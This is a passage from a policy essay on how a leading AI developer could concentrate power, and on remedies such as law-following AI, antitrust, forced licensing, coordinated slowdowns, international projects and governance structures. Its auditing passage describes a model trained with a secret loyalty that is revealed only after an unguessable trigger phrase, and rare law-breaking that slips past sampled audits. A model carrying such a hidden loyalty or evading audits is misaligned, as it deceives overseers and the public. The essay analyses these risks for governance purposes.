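If research ran ten times faster, a developer could make as much progress during six days of safety testing as it makes in two months today. A regulator that allowed a month for testing would therefore let the developer gain a large private lead, but allowing only six days might let something dangerous through.

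Chan and colleagues suggest narrower measures that might be easier to run. These include giving citizens and independent groups timely access to AI that can detect and contest abuses, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. This would help the people who oversee the developer, but it wouldn't stop the developer from competing with its customers. Overseers might also still be using the developer's own model to investigate it, so they would need to know whether its answers favored the developer.

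### Training AI to obey the law

Cotra's other proposal is to make developers train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had already worked out a version of this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). Their AI does what its owner wants but refuses to break the law. They call an AI without this limit an "AI henchman".

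The proposal addresses step 5. AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the resistance to a coup that a government loses when it replaces soldiers and officials with AI. Because the AI would refuse such orders from both the president and the company's chief executive, this is one of the few safeguards that don't strengthen one at the expense of the other.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that punishing owners after an AI causes harm would be enough. Victims may not discover what the AI did or be able to prove that it caused the harm, a company may not have the money to pay, and officials are often immune from lawsuits. They would instead test AI agents before the government used them in high-stakes work and reject any that scored too low. They are less sure what to require of private companies, because a strict approval system could hold back innovation and limit personal freedom.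 A milder option is to make developers disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably they do so.

Most of what a dominant developer might want to do is legal, though. It can usually charge what customers will pay, keep its best system to itself and enter its customers' businesses without committing a crime. A law-following AI would still have collected the rents in Pullman's company town, so the proposal protects people much better against a coup than against the kind of control Pullman had there.

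The law also has gaps where AI is concerned. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI does them at enormous speed and scale. Many offences depend on intent, which is difficult to apply to a machine. And people who control the legislature can change the law that the AI obeys.

AI that obeys the law too strictly could also be a problem. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with speed limits. Someone would also have to decide whether the AI should follow a law's exact words or its purpose.

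Verifying how a model behaves may be the hardest part. Suppose a model breaks the law in one of every 10,000 situations. An auditor who tries 1,000 situations has about a 10% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If customers use the model ten million times, it will break the law about 1,000 times. A secret loyalty is harder to detect, because the developer could train the model to reveal it only after a phrase that no auditor would guess.

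A model can know what the law requires and still ignore it. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, but those grades don't show whether it would obey the law. To check whether a model will obey, an auditor would need to examine how the company trained it, then confirm that the model in use is the one examined. That probably requires people inside the company.

### Keeping several companies level

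Antitrust law can help preserve alternatives for customers and governments by stopping the leading developer from buying its rivals or signing deals that shut them out.

American antitrust law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, so a developer that got far ahead because its AI was good at AI research might never break the law. Courts are also reluctant to order a company to help its competitors, although they have done so to remedy illegal conduct, as in the Google case.

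Congress could go further and require the leader to license its methods to rivals even if it had done nothing wrong. If research moved at ten times today's pace, a three-month lead would give the leader an advantage of a factor of about 16. Requiring it to share each improvement within a month would cut that to about 2.5, if rivals could use the improvements at once.

Forced licensing would give the leading developer less reason to invest, and rivals without enough chips might gain little from it. It would also give more organizations access to dangerous methods. A company that had spent billions on a discovery would fight hard against giving it away a month later, and would probably claim that its most valuable discoveries were too dangerous to share.

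Another objection to keeping companies level is Cotra's worry that a tighter race leaves less time for safety. She also doubts that anyone could arrange an exact tie.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) answers that competition can improve safety too. Rivals have a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulators can also set a minimum standard for everyone. The argument about competition seems plausible for products, since customers will notice a chatbot that leaks their data, but it's less convincing for internal systems, which rivals can't examine for faults.

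### Could developers agree to slow down?

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. A limit would reduce the leader's advantage and give companies more time for safety. For example, if it held research to twice today's pace instead of ten times, a three-month lead would make the leader only about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival. But a limit would also delay the benefits of better AI, including new medicines, and a country that ignored it could overtake the rest.

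A company that slowed down alone would lose its lead, so Amodei called for the industry to coordinate in his September essay. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products resembles a cartel. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous work. Courts might also reject a safety argument from developers that agreed among themselves to delay their next models.

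AI companies have legal ways to coordinate a limit on the pace of development. They can jointly ask Congress for one, since antitrust law generally protects lobbying. Congress could impose the limit directly or exempt an agreement between the companies from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act also gives companies a legal defence when they carry out certain voluntary agreements approved by the government. Sharing methods for safety tests usually carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates.

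All of these except sharing test methods involve the government, which is probably good, because companies that met to discuss slowing down could also agree to keep prices high or shut out a competitor. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every developer except a favourite.

Safety rules can also unintentionally protect the leading developers from competition. A rule that cost each developer $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of OpenAI's revenue but half the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. California reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Chan and colleagues would apply the strongest rules only near the frontier. A challenger could still become subject to those rules just as it was about to catch up. This is a stronger argument against slow,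 expensive licences than against reporting, which costs much less.

### One project or many?

A government could also stop its AI developers from racing one another by merging them into one project. In a 2024 analysis, Forethought tentatively concluded that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the Western model. The Western project would have more money for security and fewer systems to guard, but it would also attract more serious attacks.

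A single project would more clearly concentrate power, because it would have no Western rivals to expose its misconduct or push it to sell its best system. It would probably also work closely with the president. To limit its power, Forethought suggests, for example, letting many companies adapt and resell its models, or forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also proposes specialised auditors, a risk team separate from the people managing the risks, and a plan for dealing with an internal power grab.

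Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring these limits once it was powerful enough. A company that refuses to sell loses customers to its rivals, but a single project would have no rivals to lose customers to if it dropped its safeguards. Having separate companies is therefore a stronger protection than promises in one project's rules.

Other countries might supply some of the missing pressure. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a project run by a group of democracies, despite concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Its model is Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer match than the Manhattan Project because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial.

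The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to train into a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries, so the United States would have to persuade at least five others. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each would also hold an encrypted part of the model.

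These protections are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they might have to work within minutes. If American soldiers entered a data centre while the model was running, the other countries would need to switch the model off before anyone could copy it. The kill switches would also give eight other governments, and anyone who hacked the switches, a way to disrupt services that hospitals relied on.

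The bigger drawback is that members would ban frontier training outside the project. Customers would have no comparable system to switch to, and most of the world's people would have little say in how the project was run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies while keeping frontier AI available to many buyers. This less drastic approach would give more governments bargaining power without requiring them to create a monopoly first.

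### Sharing the money

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper whose ideas included shorter working weeks and public wealth funds. A public wealth fund invests on behalf of citizens, so it could own part of an AI company and pay people a share of the profits.

The payments would be small unless the company became enormous. If a fund owned 10% of a developer that made $500 billion a year in profit and paid it all out, each of about 340 million Americans would get roughly $150 a year. With a profit of $5 trillion, each would get about $1,500, which wouldn't replace a lost salary.

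Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed in 2020, a developer promises to give away part of any profits above a threshold such as 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion today. The promise costs little now because the company will probably never make that much. A company that did might be powerful enough to break the promise, so the proposal depends on making it legally binding while courts can still enforce it.

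Neither proposal gives the public any say in what the developer does. Someone who gets a cheque from the company still can't choose which problems it researches or stop it from cutting off a hospital's access to its AI. A fund could buy voting shares, but if it bought enough to control the company, whoever ran the fund would control the AI.

Critics also doubted OpenAI's motives. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, quotes Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, who called OpenAI "the most interested party" but thought its paper deserved serious attention. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described the paper as cover for "regulatory nihilism". He argued that such large changes won't happen without a hard political fight, and he wanted the industry to put its lobbying money behind them. Goldman reports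 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was instead the biggest donor to a group campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

### Who could overrule the chief executive?

Outside rules may be less necessary if someone inside the company can block its decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all have unusual governance arrangements, which Mint argues depart from the usual safeguards against control by one person. Mint also notes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met good-governance standards on paper.

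Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can also block the release of a model. But the company could still use the model internally, so blocking a release could give OpenAI exclusive access to a system the committee considered too dangerous to sell. When the structure took effect, almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company board they were supposed to oversee.

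Anthropic has a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Those directors could dismiss Amodei or order the company to change course. The trust is more independent than OpenAI's foundation, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Investors would have a strong reason to attempt this if the trust blocked something very profitable.

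Elon Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX through special shares. Other shareholders can sell their stock, or sue if he breaks the law, but neither would stop him from keeping a powerful model for himself.

Even the best of these arrangements gives no vote to the hospitals, workers and governments that might come to depend on the company. A trustee who thinks the chief executive has gone too far can replace the board, but a hospital that loses access to the company's systems still has to ask the company to restore it. To give the hospital an appeal, a legislature would have to let an independent regulator or court overturn the company's decision quickly enough to keep the hospital running.
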